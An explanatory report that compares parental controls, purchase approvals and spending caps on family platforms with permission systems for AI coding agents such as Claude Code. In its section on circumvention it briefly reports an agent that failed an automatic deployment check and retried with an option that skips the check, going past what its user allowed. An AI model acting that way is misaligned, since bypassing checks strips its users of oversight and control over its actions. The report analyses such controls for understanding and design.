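# What parental controls and guardian approvals show about delegating authority to software agents

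## What it means to give a child or a software agent limited authority

Parental controls are settings that let a parent or guardian limit what a child can do on a phone, a games console or an online service. Permission systems similarly limit what AI agents can do. These agents are programs that use an AI model to take actions for a user, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Both parental controls and permission systems allow some actions, block others and require a person's approval for others.

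Under the procedure in Apple's support page *Approve what your child can purchase and download with Ask to Buy*, a child's request for an App Store game reaches a parent as a notification, and the game downloads only if the parent approves. The AI company Anthropic documents a similar step in the Manual mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. Before the agent runs `npm test`, a command that starts a project's automated tests, a prompt shows the programmer the command and waits. The programmer can allow it once, allow it and stop being asked about similar commands, or refuse. Interactive sessions now usually start in "auto mode" instead, where an automatic checker (software that judges an agent's proposed action in place of a human approver) does the review.

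The parent and the programmer are supervisors, who grant authority and answer for its use. The child and the coding agent are delegates, the parties that act under that authority. The platform is the company that builds the control, here Apple or Anthropic.

In the law of agency, a "principal" and an "agent" agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Neither a child buying a game with a parent's money nor a software agent fits this model well. The child is acting for the child's own enjoyment, and the software does not give consent as a hired person does.

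Platforms have their own interest in how strict a control is, since many earn money from the children it restricts. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, cites a Harvard study that put six major platforms' 2022 US advertising revenue from users under 18 at $11 billion, including $2 billion from children 12 and under. Makers of agents also gain when users interrupt less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Unlike Apple with its parental controls, Anthropic makes both the delegate and the control.

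An agent that shops or books travel acts on a site run by another company. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model who should control the agent's access to such a site. They grant that the company has good reasons to restrict automated use, which can strain servers, weaken fraud detection or expose other people's data. But a company that also certifies which agents are safe could use the safety rules to raise rivals' costs or protect its own assistant.

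### Four questions about the limits

Delegated authority is permission to act that one party holds because another party granted it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, separate it from the mere splitting of a job into parts, because delegation also hands over authority and responsibility and so raises the matter of who is accountable for the result. Four questions describe how far a particular grant goes:

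- Which actions may the delegate take?
- Up to what amount?
- For how long?
- How does the supervisor take the authority back?

Zhang and Xu give nearly the same list. They say a user has explicitly authorized an agent only if the user knows which agent it is, what data it will see, what it may do, how long its access lasts and which actions need separate confirmation.

The first question requires finer distinctions than people usually make when they agree to something. Permission to compare products does not include permission to pay for one, and Zhang and Xu would likewise separate permission to summarize messages from permission to send them. A parent may want to let a child install a free game but not buy things inside it.

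Limits on amounts usually apply to money, but they can also apply to hours of screen time or the number of files an agent may delete. A limit on a total is harder to enforce than a limit on a single action because it requires keeping count. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of technical work, describes mechanisms that track what has already happened, which limits several agents share, and which permissions someone has since withdrawn.

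Tomašev and colleagues propose that how long an agent holds a permission should depend on the stakes. An agent doing routine work that is easy to undo could hold one indefinitely. In high-stakes fields such as health care, the permission would last only as long as the task, with human approval beforehand where appropriate.

Zhang and Xu argue that a user should be able to end an agent's access without closing the underlying account, and that doing so should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any action in progress. An agent may also have passed part of its task and authority to other agents. VERA, a system in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, maps these grants as a network. An agent further along the network keeps its access as long as one valid route to it remains, so a supervisor who wants to stop that agent has to cut every route.

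Withdrawing a permission also doesn't undo what the delegate has already done with it. A parent can remove a game from a child's phone but may not recover the money the child spent on it. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks that are easy to undo, such as drafting an email, from those that are not, such as sending an email, making a financial trade or deleting a database.

### The instruments that set the limits

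The same four controls appear on family platforms and in systems for agents. The spending cap is a kind of standing rule, but it has its own row here because it is the only one that deals directly with amounts.

| Instrument | What it is | Question it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | A bundle of permissions for a whole class of delegates, such as all accounts under 13 | Which actions |
| Approval request | A question to the supervisor before one particular action, which waits for the answer | Which actions, one at a time |
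| Standing rule | A permission or ban, fixed in advance, that applies to every matching action without asking again | Which actions, and for how long |
| Spending cap | A limit on the total a delegate may spend in a period without asking | Up to what amount |
| Override | A supervisor's power to reverse, suspend or make an exception to a rule at any time | How the authority comes back |

A tier saves effort because nobody has to make decisions about each individual, but it gives a cautious 12-year-old and a reckless one the same permissions. Age is the obvious basis for sorting children, and agents have no equivalent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest sorting agents by track record. An agent that had earned little trust would work under low transaction limits and mandatory oversight, while one with a good reputation would run with little intervention.

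An approval request lets the supervisor look at the actual game or command, but each request takes some attention and leaves the delegate waiting. With a standing rule, the supervisor avoids this by deciding before knowing the details of the case. The programmer can turn an answer about one command into a rule about a family of commands with one keystroke, by picking the option that skips the question in future. Anthropic notes that Claude Code also applies the rule in later sessions on the same project.

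A parent who has restricted apps by age rating can still allow a particular app, and Apple lets the parent withdraw that exception at any time.

### AI agents, and why their users cannot check every step

Definitions of "AI agent" vary between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 30 widely used products, sets four conditions for inclusion rather than choosing one definition. The system must do most of a task with little human oversight. It must pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, which in practice means making at least three tool calls (uses of an outside program or service) without help. It must be able to change things outside the conversation, for example by writing files. And it must handle loosely worded instructions on more than one narrow kind of job.

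Anything that meets those conditions produces many steps. Anthropic estimates that a developer who answers every prompt makes dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Many of the steps are also hard to understand. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a journalist who tested Claude Code recalls often not understanding what a command was for, getting annoyed at the repeated questions, and then giving blanket permission for many common commands. This difficulty comes partly from how agents work. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that planning steps, retrieved documents and other agents can all come between what the user asked for and what the program finally does. A person who sees only the last command may be unable to tell whether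 it serves the original request.

Another reason is that an agent saves a person little work if that person has to check each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarizes Anthropic's study of millions of interactions. Experienced users moved away from approving each action, and the top users let the agent run for more than forty minutes at a stretch. Experienced users also interrupted more often when something looked unusual, so some of their supervision had moved from before the action to during it. How many agents one person can oversee reliably and without excessive fatigue is an open problem. Tomašev and colleagues call this number the "span of control," a term borrowed from management.

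Parents cannot watch everything either. But a child asks for games at a child's pace, and most parents can tell what a game is.

### Three tests for a control

**Circumvention** means reaching a restricted result by defeating or going around the control. A child might use an adult's unlocked phone, or move to an app that has no restrictions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts incidents from Anthropic's internal log, describes an agent that tried to deploy software, failed an automatic check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. The definition depends on whether the control holds, not on the delegate's motive. Anthropic classes much of this behavior as overeager, meaning that the agent went past what the user had allowed while working on the user's task, so a control that stops only ill-intentioned delegates would miss it.

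**Approval fatigue** is the decline in attention that makes people approve repeated requests without judging them. Legal texts call it consent fatigue. The approval rate alone cannot show whether it has happened, because a supervisor who approves nearly everything may have stopped reading the requests, or nearly all of the requests may be harmless. A better measure is the share of bad requests the supervisor refuses, and whether that share falls as the requests accumulate.

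**Usability** means that people can set up a control and keep it running. Before a first purchase request can arrive, Apple asks a parent to set up a family group, give the child a separate account in it, update every device in the group and make sure an adult is in the child's contacts. Rules for agents require care with syntax. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a space before the wildcard determines whether a rule about the command `ls` also covers a different program called `lsof`.

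A control can do well on one test and badly on another. An outright ban requires no approvals, so it causes no approval fatigue, but it may give a teenager a strong reason to look for a way around it. A request system that nobody can bypass may still protect very little if the parent taps "approve" without looking. Even a technically strong control doesn't help a family that never managed to switch it on.

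### The evidence is uneven

Research on families consists largely of surveys, which reach many people and give a fair idea of which tools parents say they use. They are less reliable about what children do out of a parent's sight. In a 2023 Microsoft survey that the California State Assembly cites, 74% of teenagers reported encountering an online risk in the past year, while 62% of parents believed their child had. Figures on how often children get around parental controls also depend on whether parents or children answered.

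Few experiments have been done on parents, and few studies have tested whether parental controls change anything. A 2023 review by Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone, quoted by the California State Assembly, found only one study that compared children's online experiences before and after the use of parental controls, and that study reported no effect. Most of the other work relied on parents' own impressions or satisfaction. Product documents, enforcement cases and interviews provide other kinds of evidence. A platform's support page is good evidence of how a control is supposed to work. A regulator's case can document a failure in detail, and an interview can better explain why a parent gave up on a setting, but neither shows how common the problem is.

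Researchers have recently begun to test directly what people allow software agents to do. In the largest such experiment covered by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task, replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and recorded who approved it. This design measures people's judgment directly, which a survey cannot do. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. The company that commissioned the study was also about to make an alternative to human approval its default.

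Other writing on agents covers how permission systems should work. Surapani and colleagues review 89 sources to derive design requirements, and Zhang and Xu say they chose the values behind their numerical results to illustrate a mechanism. Public information on the products is limited. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

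## Product rules for age tiers and guardian overrides

Most family platforms sort children into tiers by age and then let a parent override the limits for one child. Apple has two tiers for minors. According to Apple's *Family Sharing and parental controls overview for kids and teens*, a parent has to create the account for a child under 13, while teenagers from 13 to 17 can create their own in some places. Google's Family Link, which lets parents supervise a child's Google account and Android devices, is mandatory under 13 and optional from then on. The gaming platform Roblox has narrower tiers, with separate accounts for ages 5 to 8 and 9 to 15 (Roblox, 2026). Meta puts every teenager on Instagram into a Teen Account, which limits who can contact them and what they see, according to Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*. ChatGPT also has protections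 for teenagers, but under the rules in OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent gets controls only after linking accounts with the teenager.

The table gives the general rules in late 2026. Local law makes some of them stricter.

| System | Tiers | Starting permissions | Who may loosen them | What changes with age | Can the child end supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple child accounts and Screen Time | Under 13; 13–17 | Adult-website filter and warnings about nudity and gore are on under 18; purchase and download approval is on under 13 | A parent or guardian | At 18 the user can manage Screen Time or leave the family group | Not under 13; at 13–17 only with the family organizer's permission if Screen Time is on |
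| Google Family Link | Under 13; 13–17 | Supervised use of Google services under 13; supervision is optional from 13 | The supervising parent | At 13 the old settings continue until the child updates the account | Only with a parent's approval until 18, though Google's help pages conflict |
| Roblox | Kids, 5–8; Select, 9–15; full platform, 16 and over | Kids: mild games only, chat off. Select: more games and chat as the child gets older | A linked parent, for example by allowing text chat at 5–8 | Some parental powers end at 13; full access from 16 requires an age check | The child cannot choose the tier, which follows an age check or a verified parent |
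| Meta's Instagram Teen Accounts | 13–15; 16–17 | Limits on contact and content | A parent under 16; from 16 the teenager, except for the content setting | At 16 most changes stop needing permission | The limits apply even without a supervising parent; under-16s cannot loosen them alone |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Teenagers under 18 | Most features on; extra content safeguards once accounts are linked | The linked parent | Parental controls end at 18 | Yes, at any time, and the parent gets a notice |

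The platforms differ a lot in what happens when a parent does nothing. A Teen Account starts strict, so the parent mostly decides whether to loosen it. ChatGPT starts with most features available, and a parent who wants fewer has to link the accounts and turn features off. Apple falls in between. If a parent delays finishing a child's account setup, Apple (2025) applies child-appropriate defaults in the meantime, but the parent has to choose any time limits.

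Meta reports that 97% of US teenagers aged 13 to 15 have stayed under Instagram's restrictions. This is weak evidence that families like the restrictions, because these teenagers need a parent's permission to loosen any of them. Some parents may have refused, and some teenagers may never have asked. Meta also published the figure on a page defending itself against lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Outside tests are needed to establish whether the restrictions work as designed.

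### Birthdays and exits

When a supervised child turns 13, Google emails both parent and child. If the child ignores the email, the existing supervision continues. To move to the teenage version, the child has to open the email, review the settings and agree to them. Until the child is 18, ending supervision altogether requires a parent's approval.

That last rule is new. In January 2026 The Independent reported that Google planned to require formal parental approval before a teenager could leave a supervised account. Another Google help page still describes a looser rule for teenagers whose families added supervision to an existing account. These teenagers can stop supervision without a parent's approval, but Google then notifies the parent and locks the teenager's supervised Android devices for 24 hours. The stricter rule is probably current, because it matches the announced change. A parent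 who relies on the wrong page will be mistaken about whether a 15-year-old can leave supervision without approval.

The teenager can still leave supervision, but the 24-hour lock makes leaving inconvenient and hard to hide. The lock is stricter in Japan, where if a minor stops supervision on a Pixel phone without permission, the phone stays locked until a parent unlocks it or the owner turns 18.

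According to Apple's *How to leave or remove a member from a Family Sharing group*, a 13- to 17-year-old can leave a group only after the adult who organizes it turns off Screen Time, Apple's set of device limits. A child under 13 can't leave, but the organizer can move the child's account to another family or delete it.

On ChatGPT, by contrast, a teenager can unlink their account in the settings menu. This control seems much weaker, but a strict exit rule would also achieve less on ChatGPT than on a supervised phone. A teenager who cannot unlink a ChatGPT account may be able to open a second one, while replacing a supervised phone is much harder.

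### Two 14-year-olds

Roblox and Instagram apply the same rules to teenagers of the same age even when one is much more careful than the other. One 14-year-old might ask a parent before answering a stranger's message and stop playing at bedtime without being told, while another born on the same day shares passwords with people met online and plays until three in the morning. Roblox gives both of them a Select account, and Instagram requires both to ask a parent before loosening the settings on a Teen Account.

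These tiers depend only on a birth date, so a company can apply them to millions of accounts at little cost and without monitoring how anyone behaves. Families also know in advance when the rules will change. A test of maturity would need much more information about each child, and parents would dispute the results.

Age predicts readiness only roughly, and the cutoffs vary by country. Apple requires a parent's consent for an account under 13 in most places, under 14 in Spain, under 15 in France, under 16 in Germany and under 18 in Brazil. A 14-year-old therefore needs consent in France but not in Spain, though children mature at the same rate in both countries.

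Apple uses a child's age partly to advise parents. Its new Time Allowances, which limit how long a child spends on categories of apps such as games, come with guidance for the child's age. Apple (2026) calls this guidance a "helpful starting point" that parents can adjust.

Overrides can correct the tier for both 14-year-olds if their parents are paying attention. The careful teenager's parent can agree to looser Instagram settings, and the reckless one's parent can cut Instagram to 15 minutes a day. Without an involved parent, the careful teenager has to wait until 16 for looser settings, and the reckless one has only the default protections. Some overrides end at a set age. Roblox (2026) lets parents check a child's friend list only until the child turns 13, so the reckless 14-year-old's parent has already lost a tool that might still be useful.

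Age-based controls also depend on the account having the correct birthday and belonging to the child who is using it. Apple's *Child Safety* warns that some safeguards may not be enabled if the account's birthday is wrong or the child uses a device signed in to someone else's account. Meta uses AI to find suspected teenagers who have registered as adults. Roblox requires users aged 16 and over to show identification or have software estimate their age from their face before they get full access, according to Tech Edition's *Roblox adds age-based Kids and Select accounts globally*.

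### ChatGPT's parental controls

OpenAI launched these controls in September 2025. A parent can invite a teenager by phone number or email address, or the teenager can invite the parent, and nothing changes until the other accepts. A parent can link with several teenagers, but a teenager can link with only one parent at a time.

Linking a parent's account to a teenager's automatically adds safeguards that reduce graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The parent can turn these safeguards off, but that doesn't give the teenager an adult account. The teenager can't change any settings the parent manages while the accounts are linked.

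The other settings cover specific features:

- Voice mode, image generation and saved memories start on, and the parent can turn each of them off.
- Use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models starts off.
- Study Mode starts off. If the parent turns it on, new chats begin in that mode, but the teenager can still use ChatGPT normally for other things.
- Quiet hours, a period when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, also start off.

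Parents can set only one window of quiet hours. A parent who wants to block both the school day and the night would also have to block the hours between them. Some changes to the settings apply only to conversations that start after the change.

Two further settings limit ChatGPT Work, an AI agent the teenager can use to run code and visit websites. The parent can stop its code from connecting to online services and can separately turn off its built-in browser. Both permissions are on by default. A parent who turns off only network access for code may think the agent is offline, although it can still open web pages. Search and plugins also have separate controls.

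Parents cannot read the teenager's conversations or watch them in real time. Apple and Google also restrict what parents can see. Apple's controls let a parent decide whom a child may message but not read the messages, and Family Link does not show a parent the child's emails or past searches. Parents on all three systems can limit a child's activity without seeing everything the child writes.

ChatGPT makes a narrow exception for signs of serious self-harm risk. When automated systems detect them, a small team of trained reviewers examines the case. If the reviewers find signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by text message, email or phone notification. The alert includes only the information needed to support the teenager, along with resources such as crisis helplines. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, and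 judged that better than staying silent.

On July 13, 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to cases where it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update on the Finnish version of the launch post, *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025). The company does not intend the alerts to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. Parents will therefore hear nothing about most of what a teenager discusses, including much that they might want to know. This limit protects the teenager's privacy and probably keeps the alerts rare enough for parents to take them seriously.

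If the teenager unlinks the accounts, OpenAI notifies the parent, but by then the parent has lost control of the settings. When OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older, it notifies both the user and the parent, removes the parental controls and turns off the teen protections. The parent can then send a new invitation, which the user can refuse.

### How a parent makes and withdraws an exception

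Apple's procedure for a single app shows how an exception works. Apple's *Manage your child's access to apps and app requests* describes these steps:

1. The child tries to download an app with an age rating above the limit the parent has set, and a message explains that the child needs permission.
2. The child asks for an exception, and the parent receives the request in Apple's Messages app.
3. The parent can open the app's page, look at the details of its age rating, and approve or decline.
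4. If the parent does not approve within 24 hours, the child has to ask again.
5. An approved app joins a list of allowed apps, which the parent can open at any time to block it again.

An unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal, so a busy parent does not let anything through by accident. An exception for one app leaves the general age limit in place for other apps. If the parent withdraws the exception, the app stays on the child's phone but appears dimmed and won't open.

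Apple's exception normally lasts until the parent removes it, although in some places a significant change to the app requires a new approval. Over a few years, a child could accumulate many exceptions that nobody has reviewed since they were approved. Google's *Get started with Family Link* describes an exception that ends by itself. A parent can give a child "bonus time" for one day without changing the regular daily limit.

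According to the same page, Google applies the daily limit to each device separately, so a child with a two-hour limit and two Android devices gets four hours. An iPad adds more time, because Family Link can't supervise Apple devices.

A parent who needs to stop something quickly can also lock the child's whole device remotely with Family Link. Apple's redesigned Screen Time lets a parent limit access with a tap, for example during a meal. Blocking a single app through Family Link takes about five minutes, or until the device next connects to the internet. If the child is using the app at the time, Google first gives a one-minute warning. A block is therefore fast enough to end a game that has gone on too long, but too slow to stop a message the child is about to send.

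Both Apple and Google allow a second guardian, which is useful when the first is at work or asleep. On Google's Family Link, the adult who manages the family group can add another parent, as a guide from Tyler Elementary School explains. Apple sends purchase requests to the family organizer and to every adult the organizer has named as a parent or guardian. Only one of them has to answer, so the more permissive parent may decide by answering first. ChatGPT avoids that problem by linking only one parent, but the other parent then gets no safety alerts.

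*Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026) announces an assistant, based on Google's AI model Gemini, that adjusts parental controls when a parent asks. This could help parents who give up on menus. But because software changes the child's permissions, the parent has to check that the changes match the request.

### Acting before or after the event

Some parental controls, such as age tiers, blocked apps, lists of approved contacts, quiet hours and approval requests, stop an action before it happens. On a Roblox Kids account, for example, chat stays off until a parent allows it. The child can then chat only by text with users of similar ages or with "Trusted Friends," people the family knows.

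Other controls let parents respond only after something has happened. Apple's activity reports show parents which apps a child has been using. Apple can also alert parents when someone enters the Screen Time passcode on the child's device. The alert doesn't stop a child who has learned the passcode, but the parent will know to change the passcode.

Controls that act afterwards do not make the child wait, and they let a teenager make more decisions alone. They work best when the parent can still do something useful. A parent who sees that a child spent five hours on a game can set a limit for tomorrow, but a report that the child sent a photo to a stranger comes too late to get the photo back. ChatGPT's self-harm alert comes after the conversation that triggered it but, if it works, before any harm.

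### Defaults and parental tools

Large platforms have recently been adding more tools for parents and users to operate. A first report by the Digital Futures for Children centre at the London School of Economics (LSE) and the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, found 128 safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat made for children between 2017 and 2024. The largest category was protection by default, such as private accounts for teenagers. For 2024 to 2026, the largest category at the same companies was tools that users operate, including parental controls, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026).

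The second report covered more companies, with 108 changes on 70 platforms, and it still found new defaults on gaming, social media and AI services. Roblox's age-based accounts are a similar change. So the move from defaults to tools happened on the four largest platforms but not across the whole industry.

A count of changes is also a poor measure of how much each one matters. Two changes could count equally even if one makes every teenager's account private, affecting millions of people, and the other adds a settings switch that affects only the families who find it. The researchers relied on platforms' announcements and policies and on asking the companies. They found little independently audited evidence on whether many of the user tools work or how many people use them.

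Steve Wood, who wrote the report and is a former deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, argues that the move to user tools shifts responsibility for safety to the child. Parental controls shift much of it to the parent, who has to find, understand and update the settings. A default protects a child even if the parent never opens the settings.

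## Product rules for purchase approvals and spending limits

Apple's and Google's app stores control children's purchases mainly through approval requests, while game platforms and children's debit cards rely mainly on spending caps.

### How Ask to Buy works

Ask to Buy covers free downloads and purchases inside apps as well as paid apps. In the United States, the family organizer can extend it from under-13s, who have it by default, to anyone under 18, according to Apple's *Turn on Ask to Buy for Family Sharing purchases on Mac*. A request goes through these stages:

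1. The child tries to get an item and asks for permission.
2. The organizer and the other guardians receive a notification.
3. One of them approves or declines the request.
4. An adult who approves then signs in to an Apple Account or uses Face ID, Apple's facial recognition.
5. The item downloads to the child's device automatically.

If the adult declines, Apple notifies the child. As with Apple's app exceptions, an unanswered request is treated as refused, and the child has to ask again if the adult dismisses the request or nobody approves it within 24 hours. This rule is useful because requests sometimes go missing. Apple's *If Ask to Buy isn't working* tells parents to check whether a Focus mode, which silences notifications, is hiding requests and whether the child's contact card has the right details.

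Anyone designing an approval system must decide what happens if nobody answers a request, who may answer it, how that person proves who they are, what the request displays, and which purchases need no request. Google made several of these choices differently.

### Who may answer, and how

On Google Play, a parent can require approval for all content, only paid content, only in-app purchases, or nothing. When a child tries to buy something, the parent approves it by entering their own password on the child's device. For a free item, the child can get approval the same way or send a request to the parent's phone, where the parent taps to approve or deny it.

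Google usually requires a parent to be in the room to approve a paid item, but not a free one. A parent in the room can look at the game and talk about it with the child. But a parent at work may be tempted to share the password, and the child could then approve later purchases alone. With Ask to Buy, parents authenticate on their own devices, so they can answer from anywhere without the child seeing a password. An authorization window, a period after one approval when further purchases don't need approval, would weaken either method.

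Google has a different procedure for families with no shared payment method. The child sends a purchase request, and the family manager (the adult who runs the family group) completes the purchase with any payment method on the manager's own account. These requests work for paid apps, in-app purchases and prepaid subscriptions, but not for Google's books or for subscriptions that renew.

The adult who approves a purchase may not be the one who pays for it. When a family shares purchases, Apple charges the child's own balance first and the organizer for the rest, according to Apple's *How to share apps and purchases with Family Sharing*. Another guardian can approve a $50 game and leave the organizer to pay for it. PlayStation's monthly spending limit has the same problem. The money comes from the family manager's wallet, but any guardian can change the limit, and PlayStation only asks guardians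 to tell the manager when they do.

### Purchases that need no request

Apple doesn't send a parent an approval request when a child redownloads one of the child's own purchases, installs an update or uses a redemption code. Apple doesn't give its reasons for these exceptions.

Ask to Buy doesn't require approval when a child downloads an old purchase again. The download is free, and in most cases a parent has already agreed to it, though that agreement may be years old. As a result, Ask to Buy won't stop a child from reinstalling a game that a parent has deleted from the child's phone.

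Updates are frequent, and many fix security problems. Requiring a parent to approve each one would send them too many notifications and leave the child's device less safe until they approved it.

Someone has usually already paid for a redemption code, so the family faces no new charge, but the parent still hasn't checked what the code unlocks. Apple's pages conflict on whether redeeming a code requires a parent's approval, since its troubleshooting page describes a request to the parent when a child redeems a product code. It is safer for parents to assume that a child can redeem codes without approval.

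Apple appears to have closed another gap. A version of its *Request and make purchases with Ask to Buy* archived in 2017 exempted apps that another family member had bought and shared, so a younger child could download an older brother's horror game without a request. These downloads now need approval. Google still exempts purchased apps shared through its Family Library and apps a parent previously installed or approved. Its age filters partly cover this gap because they keep a child from finding apps above the maturity level a parent has chosen.

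Google also exempts some purchases made with real money. In its description of the Family Link app, Google warns that approvals apply only to purchases made through Google Play's billing system. If an app charges through another system, even a parent who has chosen approval for "all content" will not get a request.

One approval can also cover many charges. Some apps on Google Play offer automatic purchase plans, in which the user agrees once and is then charged whenever a balance runs low. Google's example is a charge for 200 coins each time the balance falls below 100, which could happen several times a day. It is unclear from Google's help page whether a supervised child can start such a plan. If a child can, a parent could approve what looks like a single purchase and be charged repeatedly.

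### Renewed consent when an app changes

A parent might approve a drawing app that later adds chat with strangers. Renewed consent requires a new approval when something already approved changes. Apple says changes such as a new feature or an updated age rating can trigger a request.

The feature is available only in certain places, mostly where local law requires it. Elsewhere, an approval generally covers later versions of the app. Google says a child doesn't need approval for an update, even one that expands the app's permissions, and advises parents to review installed apps regularly.

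Apple's *Implementing age assurance and permissions* includes a sample app that shows developers how to ask for a parent's consent when an app changes. The sample app first checks whether local rules require that consent, then asks for the user's age range. If the user is a minor, it sends the parent a description of the change. The child can keep using the app if the parent approves, but loses access to the whole app if the parent refuses. Users who first installed the app after the change skip these steps.

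On Google Play, the developer decides whether a change is significant enough to need parental consent. The developer also writes the description of the change, which Google passes on to parents word for word. This is a weakness, because a developer who wants parents to agree has a reason to make a new chat feature or a new way to spend money sound harmless. With an ordinary purchase request, the parent can at least look at the app's page in the store.

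Developers also have to enforce the parent's answer. Google tells the app whether the parent has approved, declined or not yet answered, and the developer must restrict the new features accordingly. If a parent ignores the request, the child's access to those features depends on how well the developer has followed the rules.

Google also combines requests. Suppose a parent declines a chat feature in March, and in June the same app adds a tool that the parent likes. The June request includes both changes, so the parent cannot approve the tool without also approving the chat feature. The request shows at most the ten most recent descriptions, so if more than ten changes had built up, the parent would approve some without reading about them.

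In a few places, parents can't turn approval off. Because of a state law, Apple turns on Ask to Buy for everyone under 18 whose account was created in Texas on or after June 4, 2026. A parent who fully trusts a 17-year-old can approve each request quickly but can't stop the requests. But the rule also covers teenagers whose parents would never have found the setting. Texas parents can also revoke their consent for any app they approved earlier.

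### Monthly limits on game platforms

In most regions, Roblox offers a monthly spending limit for children under 13, according to Roblox's *How do I set up monthly spending limits on my child’s account?*. A child who reaches the limit sees a message and can't buy anything else that month.

Roblox doesn't tell parents when their child reaches the monthly spending limit. By default, it alerts linked parents when a child has spent $100, $250 and $500 in a month, and after that at every tenth transaction. A parent who sets a $30 limit would never get these alerts, even if the child hit the limit every month. To find out when that happens, the parent has to turn on notifications for every transaction, which brings back many of the interruptions that the limit avoided.

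The limit resets at the end of each calendar month, and unused money doesn't roll over. A child with a $30 limit could spend $30 on January 31 and another $30 on February 1, or $60 in two days. A shorter period reduces this problem. A limit of $7 a week allows about the same amount over a month, but the child could spend at most $14 in two days.

Roblox's limit also excludes gift cards, probably for the same reason that Apple exempts redemption codes. The limit may not apply on some consoles, and Roblox says it has no effect on spending through Xbox. Roblox advises parents to set another limit on the console, but separate limits add up, so a parent who sets $30 in each place has allowed $60.

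PlayStation's monthly spending limit is zero until an adult changes it, so a child can't spend anything in the store if the parent does nothing. To set a limit on Roblox, the parent has to link an account, find the setting and enter an amount.

Some tools that look like spending caps only send warnings. Google lets people set a monthly budget for Google Play and messages them when they are close to the amount or over it, but their purchases still go through.

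### Debit cards for children

Several companies offer debit cards that parents fund and control. A card works at many shops and websites, so one limit can cover spending that would otherwise need a separate limit on each platform. The child also can't spend more than the family has put on the card.

Cash App (2026), a US payment service, lets a parent set a monthly limit and declines anything that would exceed it, such as a $101 purchase against a $100 limit. The British card company GoHenry lets parents limit both a single purchase and a week's spending. It also caps the number of purchases at 10 a day, or 20 over four days, and parents can't change this cap. GoHenry's *Do you know your limits?* (2023) explains that the cap protects the child if someone else gets hold of the card.

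The US card company Greenlight lets parents divide a child's money among categories such as restaurants and gaming, with a general balance called Spend Anywhere. According to Greenlight's *What are Spend Controls and how do they work?*, for most categories, any spending over the limit comes out of Spend Anywhere unless the parent has turned that setting off. By default, a parent who puts $30 in gaming and $70 in Spend Anywhere therefore allows up to $100 of gaming. Only cash withdrawals have a firm limit from the start.

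Greenlight also has a form of approval. A child who is short of money at a shop can use the app to ask a parent for more, and the parent can answer right away, according to Greenlight's *What restrictions can I put on spending?*. Greenlight and Cash App both also let a parent switch the card off instantly, which stops all new purchases.

Cards can block certain shops, but the blocks are imprecise because they depend on the type of business, not on what the child is buying. GoHenry has an optional block on places that sell age-restricted goods such as alcohol. A child with this block can't buy even ice cream at a convenience store that sells beer. Greenlight's *How do I block a store or merchant?* warns of the opposite error, in which a purchase escapes a block because the payment goes through under a different business category. Cash App offers merchant blocks only on its accounts for teenagers,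 not on those for children aged 6 to 12.

Gaps in two products can combine. Greenlight refuses payments to businesses it classes as gift card sellers, but warns that it may not catch shops that sell a wide range of goods. A child could probably buy a Roblox gift card along with groceries at a supermarket and spend it without the spending counting toward Roblox's monthly limit. The parent would see a supermarket purchase in the Greenlight card's records and nothing unusual on Roblox.

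### A worked example

Suppose a child wants to make 20 purchases of $2 each in a month, for a total of $40. The parent can choose among three rules:

- The child asks before every purchase.
- The child can spend up to $30 a month without asking, and the platform declines anything beyond that.
- The same $30 limit applies to purchases of $5 or less, but anything above $5 needs approval. Purchases that the parent approves don't count toward the $30.

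The third rule is common in business. Amazon Business' *Buying Policies and Approvals* (2025) describes how a company can let employees place small orders freely but require an approver for orders above a set amount. Parents can't set this rule in the two big app stores' approval settings, because Google's four options depend on the type of item and Apple offers a single switch.

The table leaves out gift cards, refunds and other ways around the rules. The possible loss is the most the child can spend on purchases the parent hasn't individually approved. The table also includes a month in which the child wants one extra $100 item.

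| Rule | Requests in an ordinary month | Requests with the $100 item | Largest possible loss | Total spent, with the $100 item, if the parent approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 20 | 21 | $0 | $140 |
| $30 cap, no asking | 0 | 0 | $30 | $30 |
| $30 cap, approval above $5 | 0 | 1 | $30 | $130 |

In an ordinary month, the two rules with a cap give the same result. The parent gets no requests, the child makes 15 purchases, and the platform declines the last five. Asking every time reduces the possible loss from $30 to nothing, but the parent has to answer 20 requests. Many parents would probably rather risk the $30. If the platform asked the parent to approve the last five purchases instead of declining them, much as Greenlight does when a child asks for more money, the parent would answer five requests and the child could still buy all 20 items.

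The two rules with a cap treat the $100 item differently. The plain cap blocks it even if the parent is happy for the child to have it. The parent could raise the cap to $130 for the month, but the child could then spend the whole $130 on anything, including 65 purchases of $2. Under the third rule, the parent approves one request and the possible loss stays at $30. This makes the third rule the best of the three for a parent who reads requests.

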